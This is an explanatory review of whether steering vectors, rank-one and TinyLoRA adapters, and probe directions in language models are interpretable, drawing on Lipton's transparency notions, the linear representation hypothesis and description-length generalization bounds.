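# When a small trained intervention in a language model counts as interpretable

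## What is a small trained intervention, and what does calling it interpretable claim?

To make a small trained intervention in a language model, researchers freeze the model's own weights and train only a small set of extra numbers. These may form one vector that they add to the model's internal state, or a pair of thin matrices that they add to an existing weight matrix. Such interventions take little compute to train and are easy to remove. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026), for example, uses them to make models harder to jailbreak. Researchers also often call them interpretable, which means roughly that a person can understand them. Whether that is true depends on which of several quite different claims they are making when they use the word.

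### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The stream starts as a stored vector for the token, and a stack of layers then modifies it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes both parts as reading from the stream through a matrix multiplication and then adding their results back in. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector that the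 model computes at one layer and one position.

In many recent models, each layer has seven large weight matrices. Four belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine which earlier positions a position draws on, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix maps the result back to the stream. The other three belong to the MLP. The gate and up matrices expand the activation into a much longer list of numbers, called neurons, and the down matrix compresses that list back to the width of the stream.

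Elhage and colleagues describe two properties of the residual stream that matter for the rest of this report. First, what one layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer removes it, so a vector that a researcher adds at layer 20 is available to every layer after it. Second, the stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate it, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior. Nothing in the architecture therefore gives any single number in an activation a meaning of its own. If the stream represents concepts, it more likely does so as directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers. The linear representation hypothesis says that concepts do correspond to directions, and most of the methods below assume it.

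### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed vector v that researchers add to the activation h at some layer:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength. The same v goes in whatever the text is about.

Researchers can compute v from examples or train it. To compute it, Activation Addition runs two contrasting prompts through the model, records the activations at one layer and subtracts one from the other. Contrastive Activation Addition does this for many pairs and takes the mean difference, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises. To train v, researchers run the model with v added and adjust v by gradient descent to make the responses they want more probable. Strictly, only the second kind of v is trained, but once v exists both kinds work the same way, and evidence about one is often relevant to the other.

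The same vector can also serve for removal. In directional ablation, which *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) pairs with addition as the two popular ways to apply a steering vector, researchers subtract whatever part of h already lies along v:

h ← h − (h·u)u, where u is v rescaled to length one.

### Adapters

A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix instead of an activation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, A and B, whose product they add to it:

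Wx becomes Wx + BAx

If W maps d_in numbers to d_out numbers, then A is an r × d_in matrix and B is a d_out × r matrix, where the rank r is small. A compresses the input x to r numbers, and B expands them into a vector the size of the output. B starts at zero, so the adapter does nothing at the beginning of training.

Hu and colleagues wanted to make adapting a model more efficient. With r = 4 and adapters on only the query and value matrices, the file they had to store for each new task on GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They list four advantages of the method: easy switching between tasks, more efficient training, no slowdown in use, and compatibility with other methods. They do not list being understandable, an idea that came later.

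It came largely from the case r = 1. A is then a single row a, B is a single column b, and the update becomes

BAx = (a·x)b

The read direction a determines how strongly the adapter fires on a given input, and the write direction b is what it adds when it does. Everything the adapter registers about its input at that token passes through the one number a·x. This is a very appealing object to study. One can list the texts on which a·x is largest and look for what they have in common. (The lengths of a and b separately mean nothing, since doubling one and halving the other leaves the product unchanged.)

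*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts steering vectors and adapters into one formula. A linear layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W and adds a constant vector called the bias. A steering vector changes only the bias, so it adds the same thing every time, whereas a LoRA adapter changes only W, so its contribution depends on the input. The "ReLU steer" that Lowet and Kurzeja train is in between. It adds αReLU(w·h + c)v, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the direction v is fixed but a learned function of the input sets how much of it is added.

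### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property of the text from an activation:

p = σ(w·h + c)

Here σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and researchers train w and c on labelled examples. A sparse probe does the same with only a few inputs. If z is a list of neurons or other features, a sparse probe with k inputs picks a set S of k of them and computes

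p = σ(Σ wᵢzᵢ + c), with the sum running over S only.

The features often come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. It works in two steps:

f = ReLU(Eh + e), then ĥ = Df + d

Training pushes ĥ to match h while keeping most entries of f at zero. Some SAEs use a different function in place of ReLU. Each feature has a row of E, which determines when it fires, and a column of D, which is what it contributes to the reconstruction. After training, another language model usually assigns the feature a concept label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", based on the texts on which it fires most.

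A probe reads a model's activations without changing the text the model produces. It becomes an intervention when someone adds its direction w to the activation or ablates that direction. The probe's training doesn't test this use. Training picks w because it separates two sets of examples, and a direction can do that even if adding or ablating it doesn't change the model's behaviour.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured both uses on the same directions. The researchers trained probes for 500 concepts, using 144 examples per concept, and tested them at two layers of each of two Gemma 2 models from Google. As detectors, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.940, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then added the same directions to the activations, and a language model judged the resulting text for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.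 On a combined score from 0 to 2, the probe directions averaged 0.098, while asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.894.

### How small is small?

Qwen2.5-32B is an open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters. Its residual stream is 5,120 numbers wide, so a steering vector for one layer has 5,120 entries. A dense linear probe has one more, the bias. A sparse probe on ten SAE features has eleven trained numbers, though the SAE's own parameters should probably be counted too.

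A rank-one adapter trains d_in + d_out parameters for each matrix it updates, one for each input and one for each output. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the dimensions of a 32B coding model with the same architecture as Qwen2.5-32B, and *Reviser* (2026) lists matching dimensions for Qwen2.5-32B itself. The key and value matrices are narrower than the query matrix because the model has 40 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, each 128 wide.

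| Matrix | Inputs | Outputs | Numbers at rank one | Reads from | Writes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 5,120 | 5,120 | 10,240 | stream | attention heads |
| Key | 5,120 | 1,024 | 6,144 | stream | attention heads |
| Value | 5,120 | 1,024 | 6,144 | stream | attention heads |
| Output | 5,120 | 5,120 | 10,240 | attention heads | stream |
| Gate | 5,120 | 27,648 | 32,768 | stream | neurons |
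| Up | 5,120 | 27,648 | 32,768 | stream | neurons |
| Down | 27,648 | 5,120 | 32,768 | neurons | stream |
| One layer | | | 131,072 | | |

The adapter that Ward, Riechers and Shai trained in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) has 131,072 parameters for each of the model's 64 layers, or 8,388,608 in total. The matrices it modifies have roughly 31.2 billion weights, so the adapter is less than 0.03% of their size, but it is more than 1,600 times the size of a steering vector.

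A rank-one adapter can therefore have more parameters than a higher-rank one, because rank describes the update to each matrix, while the parameter count covers the whole intervention. A rank-64 adapter on a single attention output matrix would have 655,360 trained numbers, about a thirteenth as many as the rank-one adapter above. Methods such as TinyLoRA aim for far fewer. Making the update to each matrix rank one also doesn't make the total change simple. The full rank-one adapter has 448 read directions and 448 write directions, and a component in layer 10 changes the inputs to the components in layer 11, with nonlinear steps in between.

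The last two columns of the table show that no single component of a standard adapter both reads from the residual stream and writes to it. Five of the seven read from the stream and write to attention heads or neurons, where the model processes the result further before anything returns to the stream. The other two read from attention heads or neurons and write to the stream. The description of an adapter as detecting one concept in the stream and adding another to it therefore fits a ReLU steer better than it fits any single component of a standard adapter.

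### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Wu and colleagues recommend their own steering method, which learns a single direction for both detection and steering, and credit it with "interpretability advantages" that prompting lacks. Ward and colleagues report that their adapter's activations are as interpretable as MLP neurons, meaning that a language model could find a single clear theme in the texts that trigger them about as often as it could for the neurons. These are different claims, and papers have long used the same word for both. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called models interpretable without saying what that meant, and asked that anyone making such a claim first fix a specific definition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined and sorts models by Lipton's three notions of transparency.

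A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton points out that human patience varies by only a few orders of magnitude, so large models are not simulatable under any interpretation of the word.

A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The inputs have to be meaningful, which rules out models built on anonymous or heavily engineered features.

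Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, we can understand the shape of the error surface and prove that training converges to a unique solution, but we have no such guarantee for deep networks.

Lipton used these distinctions to dispute the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Linear models do have greater algorithmic transparency. But a linear model with enough inputs is not simulatable, and one with engineered inputs is not decomposable, so a compact neural network can be more transparent. Even when the inputs are meaningful, their weights can be misread. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

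These distinctions also apply to small interventions, such as adding a steering vector v. The intervention itself is simulatable, since a person could do its 5,120 additions by hand, but the model's output after the intervention is not, because it depends on 32 billion other parameters. The vector is not decomposable, because its entries are coordinates in an arbitrary basis and have no evident meaning. SAEs are partly an attempt to fix this by replacing the coordinates with named features, but they help only to the extent that the names are accurate. Algorithmic transparency depends on how v was obtained. A difference of means is a formula that always gives the same vector for the same data. A trained vector comes from gradient descent through all the later layers of a deep network, and no theorem guarantees a unique answer.

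Lipton separates all three notions from post-hoc interpretation, which means explaining a model after the fact without showing how it works. Concept labels are a form of post-hoc interpretation. Lipton warns that such explanations can be both plausible and misleading. He does not dismiss them, but asks for evidence that they achieve a stated purpose.

### Four claims

Lipton was writing about whole models. A small intervention is a part that somebody has inserted into a much larger system, and the larger system stays as opaque as before. One therefore has to ask about the part, about the system, and about the fit between them. Someone who calls such an intervention interpretable could be making any of four claims:

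1. We know what the component responds to and what it adds.
2. The base model already represents the named concept at that place, in that direction.
3. We know how the change travels through the later layers to the output.
4. A person can predict what the modified model will do on new inputs.

The first claim is only about the component, and it is easy to establish. For a steering vector it is almost automatic, because the vector adds αv whatever the input is. For a rank-one adapter, one must also explain when a·x is large. The second claim is also about the base model. It can be false even when the intervention works perfectly, because training may have found a direction that the model never uses by itself. The third claim is what people usually mean by a mechanism.

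The fourth claim can hold when the others fail, and can fail when they hold. Xu and colleagues found that as they increased the strength of an intervention, the model's preference for the target concept rose roughly in a straight line and then flattened, while its general competence fell. The curves looked similar for vectors, adapters and direct weight changes. So one can forecast the average effect of more steering without knowing how it works, though not what the model will write in reply to a particular prompt. Conversely, a person could know a mechanism in full and still find it too long to work through in their head.

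*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) describes two experiments in which the first claim holds on its own. The experiments used function vectors, which are steering vectors computed from examples rather than trained. For English-to-Spanish translation, the researchers wrote prompts with ten example pairs, and shuffled versions in which the Spanish words no longer matched the English ones. They found the attention heads whose outputs did most to restore correct answers on shuffled prompts, then averaged those outputs over 45 correct prompts to get a vector. They did the same for turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, using a Llama model for translation and a Qwen model for past tense.

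The first claim fully holds here, because Shih and colleagues know every entry of the vector, its size, and where it is added (the last token of the prompt, at one layer). The vector also works. Adding it once gave 54% in Qwen and 82% in Llama of the gain from replacing the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer.

Two tests gave evidence against the second claim, that the vector adds "translate into Spanish" to the stream in the form the model itself uses. If that were so, copying in the model's own activation from the correct prompt at that one layer should also work, but it gave only 1.4% of the gain in Qwen and a slightly negative gain in Llama. A vector shrunk to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts should work too, but it gave only 0.7% in Qwen and 1.7% in Llama. The effective vectors were 77 and 26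 times as long as the median natural difference, respectively. In Qwen the direction was not special either, since three other structured directions of the same length worked at least as well.

Little is known about the third claim. In further tests on four word tasks, Shih and colleagues added the vector and then subtracted it a few layers later, and its task-specific effect vanished. The later layers evidently depend on the vector still being there, but how they use it remains unknown. The fourth claim failed in an important test. When the researchers remapped the output labels, so that the right answer to the same task was a different word, the unmodified models followed the new mapping. The vector's effect did not reverse with the mapping, and part of it stayed attached to the old word. Anyone relying on a label such as "gives the correct answer" would have expected the effect to reverse.

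Shih and colleagues tested one layer in each of two settings, which they chose because steering worked well there. The results show that the vector does not work by restoring what the model normally has at that spot. The model may well represent the task somewhere else, or spread over several positions.

The same paper has an edit for which the second claim does hold. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then altered the activation at one of those written states, within 16 dimensions, so that it encoded a different state while the visible text stayed the same. Under the rules of the task, a model that kept its state there should apply the next move to the altered state. The models did so on 80% of items in one version of the task and 91% in the other, against about 2% for random edits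 of the same rank. When the researchers swapped the next move for another, the result changed to match. A function vector they built for the first version produced the desired next state 64% of the time on new examples, yet at most 13.4% of its squared length lay within those 16 dimensions. Someone who looked only at the outputs would have had little reason to think the two edits worked differently.

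## Do few parameters make an intervention understandable?

An intervention with few parameters should be easier to understand because there is less to examine. With an adapter of 13 trained numbers, a researcher can set each number to zero and see which behavior disappears, vary each one over twenty values and plot the model's accuracy, and test all 78 pairs for interactions. Nobody can do that with eight million numbers. A small intervention also has a short description, and finding a short description that fits the data is a large part of what scientists mean by explaining something.

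Small size does make an intervention easier to search and test. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) replaced gradient training with Bayesian optimization for adapters with four or fewer numbers. This method fits a statistical model of how accuracy depends on the adapter's numbers and uses it to pick the next setting to try. With four numbers on the Qwen2.5-7B base model, it gained 10.3 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style math problems, compared with 6.9 for ordinary reinforcement learning. At eight numbers, the advantage on that test was gone. Finding a good setting this way still doesn't require understanding why it works, because the method treats the language model as a black box and uses only the settings tried and the share of problems solved with each.

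It is harder to tell whether a short description explains anything. The best test case is TinyLoRA, the method that produced the adapters Kulkarni and colleagues searched.

### How TinyLoRA works

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) wanted adapters that take little memory and are quick to send between machines. Their method starts from the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix W into a sum of terms, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Each term multiplies the input's component along the input direction by the strength, then adds that much of the output direction to the result.

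Suppose one keeps only the r strongest terms, with the output directions as the columns of U, the strengths on the diagonal of Σ, and the input directions as the columns of V. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, freezes all three and trains a small r × r matrix R between them:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

The matrices apply from right to left. Vᵀ reduces the input to r numbers, R mixes them, Σ rescales them, and U maps the result to the output. The method needs at least one trained number per adapted matrix. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven matrices each, so adapting all of them takes at least 196 trained numbers.

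TinyLoRA gets below that minimum by not training R directly. It draws u random r × r matrices P₁, …, P_u, freezes them, and trains only the weights v₁, …, v_u in their sum:

R = Σ vᵢPᵢ, and therefore W′ = W + UΣ(Σ vᵢPᵢ)Vᵀ

The Σ inside the parentheses is an ordinary sum over i. Several matrices can share the same v. With 13 numbers for 196 matrices, each number must apply to at least 15 matrices on average. Morris and colleagues set r = 2 in their main experiments because larger values did worse.

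The value of any one of the 13 numbers has meaning only in combination with a particular set of random numbers, which contain no information about math or anything else. For example, one of the 13 might be 0.1. In a single matrix with u = 1, if the top-left entry of the random P is 0.5, the top-left entry of R is 0.05, and the adapter strengthens W's strongest term by 5%. If that entry of P were −0.9, the same 0.1 would weaken the term by 9%. The other three entries of P also change with the random draw, as do the P's of all the other matrices that share the number.

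The decomposition of W doesn't determine the signs of its directions. Flipping the sign of an input direction together with its output direction leaves W unchanged but reverses part of what R does. If two computers returned directions with different signs, the same 13 numbers would therefore produce different models. Kulkarni and colleagues store the directions with every adapter and generate the random draws from a seed in a way that doesn't depend on the type of GPU.

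One could instead multiply everything out and study the resulting change to W. This is reasonable, but it means studying 196 rank-two updates, and the description is no longer short. There is also little reason to expect each of the 13 numbers to have a separate function. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) notes that in a rank-one adapter, a single direction must produce the whole effect of fine-tuning, so it will mix several meanings. Shrinking an adapter further makes this mixing worse.

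### What 13 numbers achieved

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The model writes several answers to each problem, a checker marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable. Training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. Training 120 raised it to 95%, and training only one raised it by about 4 points. When they instead trained the model to imitate worked solutions, accuracy reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

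A second experiment trained on harder problems and tested on six benchmarks:

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 |

On these figures, training 13 parameters gives about two thirds of the average gain from training the whole model. But the starting score on GSM8K is now 88.2% instead of 76%, and the gain on it is under 4 points.

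The 76% baseline comes from the first experiment's own setup, but Morris and colleagues took the first and last rows of the second table from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which reports identical figures for the Qwen2.5-7B base model, before any instruction tuning. Morris and colleagues list them under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If they trained their own adapters on the Instruct model, as the heading implies, the rise from 40.3 to 50.1 mixes the effect of the adapter with the difference between two starting models.

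That difference could be large. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the untrained Instruct model 75.5 on MATH, the benchmark from which MATH-500 comes, slightly more than the 74.6 in the table for the model with 13 trained numbers. Prompts and length limits can shift such scores by several points, so the adapter may still have helped, but the second table doesn't show whether it did or by how much. The rise from 76% to 91% is more reliable evidence, although part of it could come from the model learning to present its answers in the format the checker accepts.

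Tiny adapters can produce large gains, but so far mostly on Qwen models. Kulkarni and colleagues' rerun covered ten models. On the Qwen2.5-7B base model, reinforcement learning gained 6.9 points on MATH-500 with 4 trained numbers and 16.9 with 256, compared with 28.5 for a standard LoRA adapter with 81 million. The Instruct version had little to gain, and even standard LoRA added only 2.9 points. On Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, adapters with up to four numbers gained at most 1.9 points. Morris and colleagues also found that Llama needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen for the same performance, and they mention the suspicion that Qwen saw similar problems during pretraining.

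Morris and colleagues hypothesize that imitation needs a bigger adapter than reinforcement learning because its training signal contains more irrelevant information. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, and that bit is relevant to the task. A worked solution carries far more, but most of it is incidental wording, which imitation training can't separate from the rest. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained TinyLoRA adapters by having a stronger model give feedback on every token the smaller one wrote. This feedback is much denser than a single mark, yet it led to about 10% more reward than direct reinforcement learning. It may matter more that the model learns from its own text than that the feedback is sparse.

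### Where the complexity went

Thirteen 16-bit numbers come to 208 bits. No method for solving word problems fits into 208 bits, so the method has to be somewhere else, and the only other place is the frozen model. In terms of description length, the number of bits needed to specify something exactly:

L(tuned model) ≤ L(frozen model) + L(update, given the frozen model)

For Qwen2.5-7B, the first term on the right is about 15 gigabytes if one simply stores the weights, and the second is 26 bytes plus a short program and a random seed. The update is short only for someone who already has the weights. Similarly, a library call number can identify one book among millions in a dozen characters without describing what is in it.

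This idea predates TinyLoRA. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) restricted a network's training to a random subspace of its weights and added dimensions until solutions first appeared. It called that number of dimensions the problem's intrinsic dimension. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the idea to pretrained language models. Training only 200 numbers, randomly projected into the full weight space, brought RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to 90% of its fully tuned performance at recognizing paraphrases. Larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions. Morris and colleagues saw the same trend in Qwen models, where bigger models needed fewer trained numbers in absolute terms.

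It is tempting to conclude that the tasks are simple. The geometry suggests something else. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) defines intrinsic dimension as a co-dimension, meaning the number of dimensions in the whole space minus the number in the set of solutions. A plane in ordinary three-dimensional space has co-dimension one, and almost any random line will hit it. A low intrinsic dimension therefore means that the set of good weights is enormous, so that even a thin random slice runs into it. Where along the line the hit occurs depends on which line one drew. The same goes for trained numbers in a random slice: the easier it is to find a solution in any slice, the less the coordinates of a particular solution reveal. (TinyLoRA's slices are only partly random, since they stay within the strongest directions of each matrix.)

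Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) give more direct evidence of how much the frozen model contributes in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They trained a steering vector for every layer and compared these vectors with standard LoRA on 17 tasks and 18 models. Average accuracy was 74.6% with the vectors, 74.5% with rank-8 LoRA and 62.0% with no training. Because the vectors are the same for every input, any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the frozen model's own computation.

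Gröger and colleagues also took trained LoRA adapters and kept only the part of their effect that was constant across inputs. This preserved 92% of the gain for simple operations, such as copying the input or returning its last word. It preserved 74% for an arbitrary letter cipher and an arbitrary word table, which the base model could not have learned beforehand. So a constant change achieves less when more of the task has to be learned from the training data. However, the input-dependent part alone also preserved 61% of the gain on the simple operations, so the gain doesn't divide neatly between the two parts.

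In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared the token choices, rather than the weights, of base models and versions that others had tuned by reinforcement learning. Their main finding is that the two rarely disagree. The tuned model preferred a different token at only 1–4% of positions, and its choice was nearly always among the base model's five most likely tokens. They also report that swapping in the tuned model's choice at just those positions reproduces its accuracy exactly, but this is expected with deterministic decoding, because the swaps write out the tuned model's own answer.

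Zeng and colleagues disagree that such training only promotes answers the base model already had. After they trained all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, it solved 13 to 30 percentage points more of the problems than the base model did, even when both had up to 128 attempts at each problem. They may well be right about full training, but it is hard to see how training only 26 bytes of parameters could give a model answers it didn't already have.

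We can know where the capability sits without knowing what the adapter does to it. Morris and colleagues know all 13 of their adapter's parameters but can only guess what it changed. Their theory is that the knowledge is already in the model and only the style has to change, perhaps towards longer answers. They don't test this, and they conclude that their results call into question "what is actually learned during RL with verification".

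### Few parameters can move a model a long way

An intervention with few parameters is not necessarily gentle, because the parameter count doesn't determine how far the weights move. The usual measure of that distance is the Frobenius norm of the change, ‖ΔW‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. TinyLoRA's update is linear in its trained vector v, so doubling every entry of v doubles the distance without changing the number of parameters.

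An adapter with few parameters can have large side effects that tests on its training tasks miss. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) trained TinyLoRA adapters with 8 to 384 parameters to make a simulated robot arm carry objects higher. One adapter with 256 parameters raised the carrying height by more than 11 centimeters on the two training tasks, and the robot still succeeded at them 92% of the time. On eight other tasks, the robot's success rate fell from 96% to 24%.

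Shrinking the update reduced its harm to other tasks. A different 256-number adapter raised the carrying height by 65 millimeters, with 54% success on the other tasks. Multiplying all its numbers by 0.6 left 32 millimeters of extra height and brought success back to 93%. More surprisingly, adding parameters also helped. Tcheng and Zhu trained adapters by reinforcement learning, then scaled each one until it kept 90% success on the other tasks. After scaling, the 256-number adapter changed carrying height about five times as much as the 16-number one. With more numbers to adjust, training could apparently find a direction that interfered less with the other tasks. These are single training runs in simulation, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the results count against the idea that the smallest adapter interferes least.

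We can't judge an update's effect by how far it moves the weights, either. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) describes random changes to a base model's weights, scaled so that each matrix's change had the same Frobenius norm as in real post-training. Of the GSM8K answers that the randomly changed models finished, 7–8% were correct, compared with 63% for the base model.

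### What a short description guarantees

There is one thing that a small update does support, and it comes with a proof. An update that takes few bits to write down cannot memorize many training examples, so if it does well on the training problems it should do nearly as well on new ones from the same source. Zhu and colleagues turned this into a bound for models tuned by reinforcement learning. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ:

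true accuracy ≥ training accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

Here C is the compressed size of the update in bits, m is the number of training problems, and n is the number of answers the researchers sample for each problem.

With 13 numbers of 16 bits each, the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, 64 answers per problem and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 12 percentage points. That gives a useful guarantee, provided the researchers fix the random matrices and the encoding in advance. For an adapter the size of Ward and colleagues' rank-one adapter, with 8.4 million numbers stored the same way, the penalty is nearly 9,000 percentage points, which is too large to guarantee anything.

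Zhu and colleagues trained a large LoRA adapter, used it to teach a TinyLoRA adapter on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and rounded each of the TinyLoRA adapter's parameters to one of five values. They did this for math, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with over 400,000 training examples for each. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the tuned model's actual accuracy. Standard rank-one LoRA on the same model gave no meaningful guarantee, however coarsely they rounded it.

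The guarantee doesn't depend on how the update works, because the formula uses only the update's compressed size and training score. Two updates with the same size and score get the same bound even if one makes the model check its arithmetic and the other makes it write longer answers. The bound also holds however the update was found, so Zhu and colleagues could use a large teacher. It covers only new problems from the same distribution as the training data. A guarantee for a different distribution requires fresh labeled examples from it, and the formula then has no term for compressed size. A proper held-out test therefore gives a guarantee for an adapter of any size, but a small adapter can also get one from the training data alone.

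This is a weak version of the claim that a person can predict what the modified model will do, since it covers only the average score.

### Do people understand smaller models better?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested people directly, in four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 participants. They estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some got a model with two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) and others got one with eight. Some saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. The two models made the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behavior had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

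Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw the coefficients of the eight-input model were the worst, even worse than those who saw no coefficients. So fewer parameters help people predict a model's output, at least when they can see the parameters and know what the inputs are.

The benefit didn't extend to catching errors. The researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because it added $350,000 per bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who got a warning that the apartment was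 unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The number of inputs had no strong effect on how well people caught errors. A later study, *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), also found no evidence that showing people fewer features made them better at picking the more accurate of two models.

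The participants were laypeople looking at one kind of model in one domain, and experts studying an adapter might do better. But an adapter's parameters are also harder to understand than the apartment model's. Anybody can understand bathrooms and floor area, whereas TinyLoRA's numbers multiply random matrices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from their model's coefficients that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design apartments it would misprice, but nobody could design a misleading math problem by reading TinyLoRA's 13 numbers.

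## Does a linear form make it understandable?

An intervention's linear form may make it understandable, even if its small size doesn't. A steering vector changes an activation by addition, and a rank-one adapter needs only a dot product and a multiplication. People know how to reason about operations like these. They can reverse a direction, double it, or measure its angle to another direction.

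People who argue that a linear intervention is understandable usually rely on both its simple arithmetic and the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that the model stores concepts as directions. If the hypothesis holds, a trained vector that makes a model more cautious would probably be the model's own direction for caution, and the label "caution" would describe something inside the model as well as an effect on its answers.

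### What the linear representation hypothesis would justify

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 paper, *Toy Models of Superposition*. It counts 612 papers that use the phrase, 447 of them from 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) points out that people mean at least three things when they say a model represents a concept linearly. One is that the differences between the words in pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" all lie along one line. Another is that a linear probe can read the concept off an activation. The third is that adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing others.

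Labeling a steering vector requires the last of these, which Park and colleagues state precisely. In their setup, the model turns a context into a vector λ, each word y has a vector γ(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary while the other stays the same. Gender and language are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Let u be the gender direction as they define it. They prove that adding more of u to λ steadily raises the odds of "queen" against "king" but does not change the odds of "roi" against "king".

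If a steering vector had this property, its label would be justified. We would know that the base model already represents the concept in that direction, and we could predict what the vector would and wouldn't change.

But the theorem covers only the last layer, where the vector contributes directly to the scores for the output words. Lee and colleagues note that the other theoretical results they surveyed have the same limit, whereas experiments usually find that steering works best in the middle layers, a mismatch nobody has explained.

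Some concepts are also not directions. Researchers found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. On a circle of seven evenly spaced points, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in directions 154 degrees apart, so no single vector can represent "one day later". Whether a concept looks linear can also depend on how one defines it. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers who claim linearity to specify the model, layer, concept and dataset, and to state whether the concept is merely readable from the activation or the model uses it to produce the output.

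Training doesn't determine which concepts are at right angles. In Park and colleagues' setup, the model's predictions depend only on the products λ·γ(y), so doubling the first coordinate of every γ and halving the first coordinate of every λ would leave every prediction unchanged. But this would turn the concept directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6.

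Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, find the same freedom inside attention heads, where one can transform the queries and undo the transformation in the keys. A rank-one adapter on a query matrix writes into this space, so the angle between the write directions of two such adapters depends partly on arbitrary coordinates. The transformation doesn't affect the residual stream, so cosines between steering vectors there are safer. But Yao and colleagues warn that steering vectors and the weights of linear probes are different kinds of object, even when they have the same number of entries.

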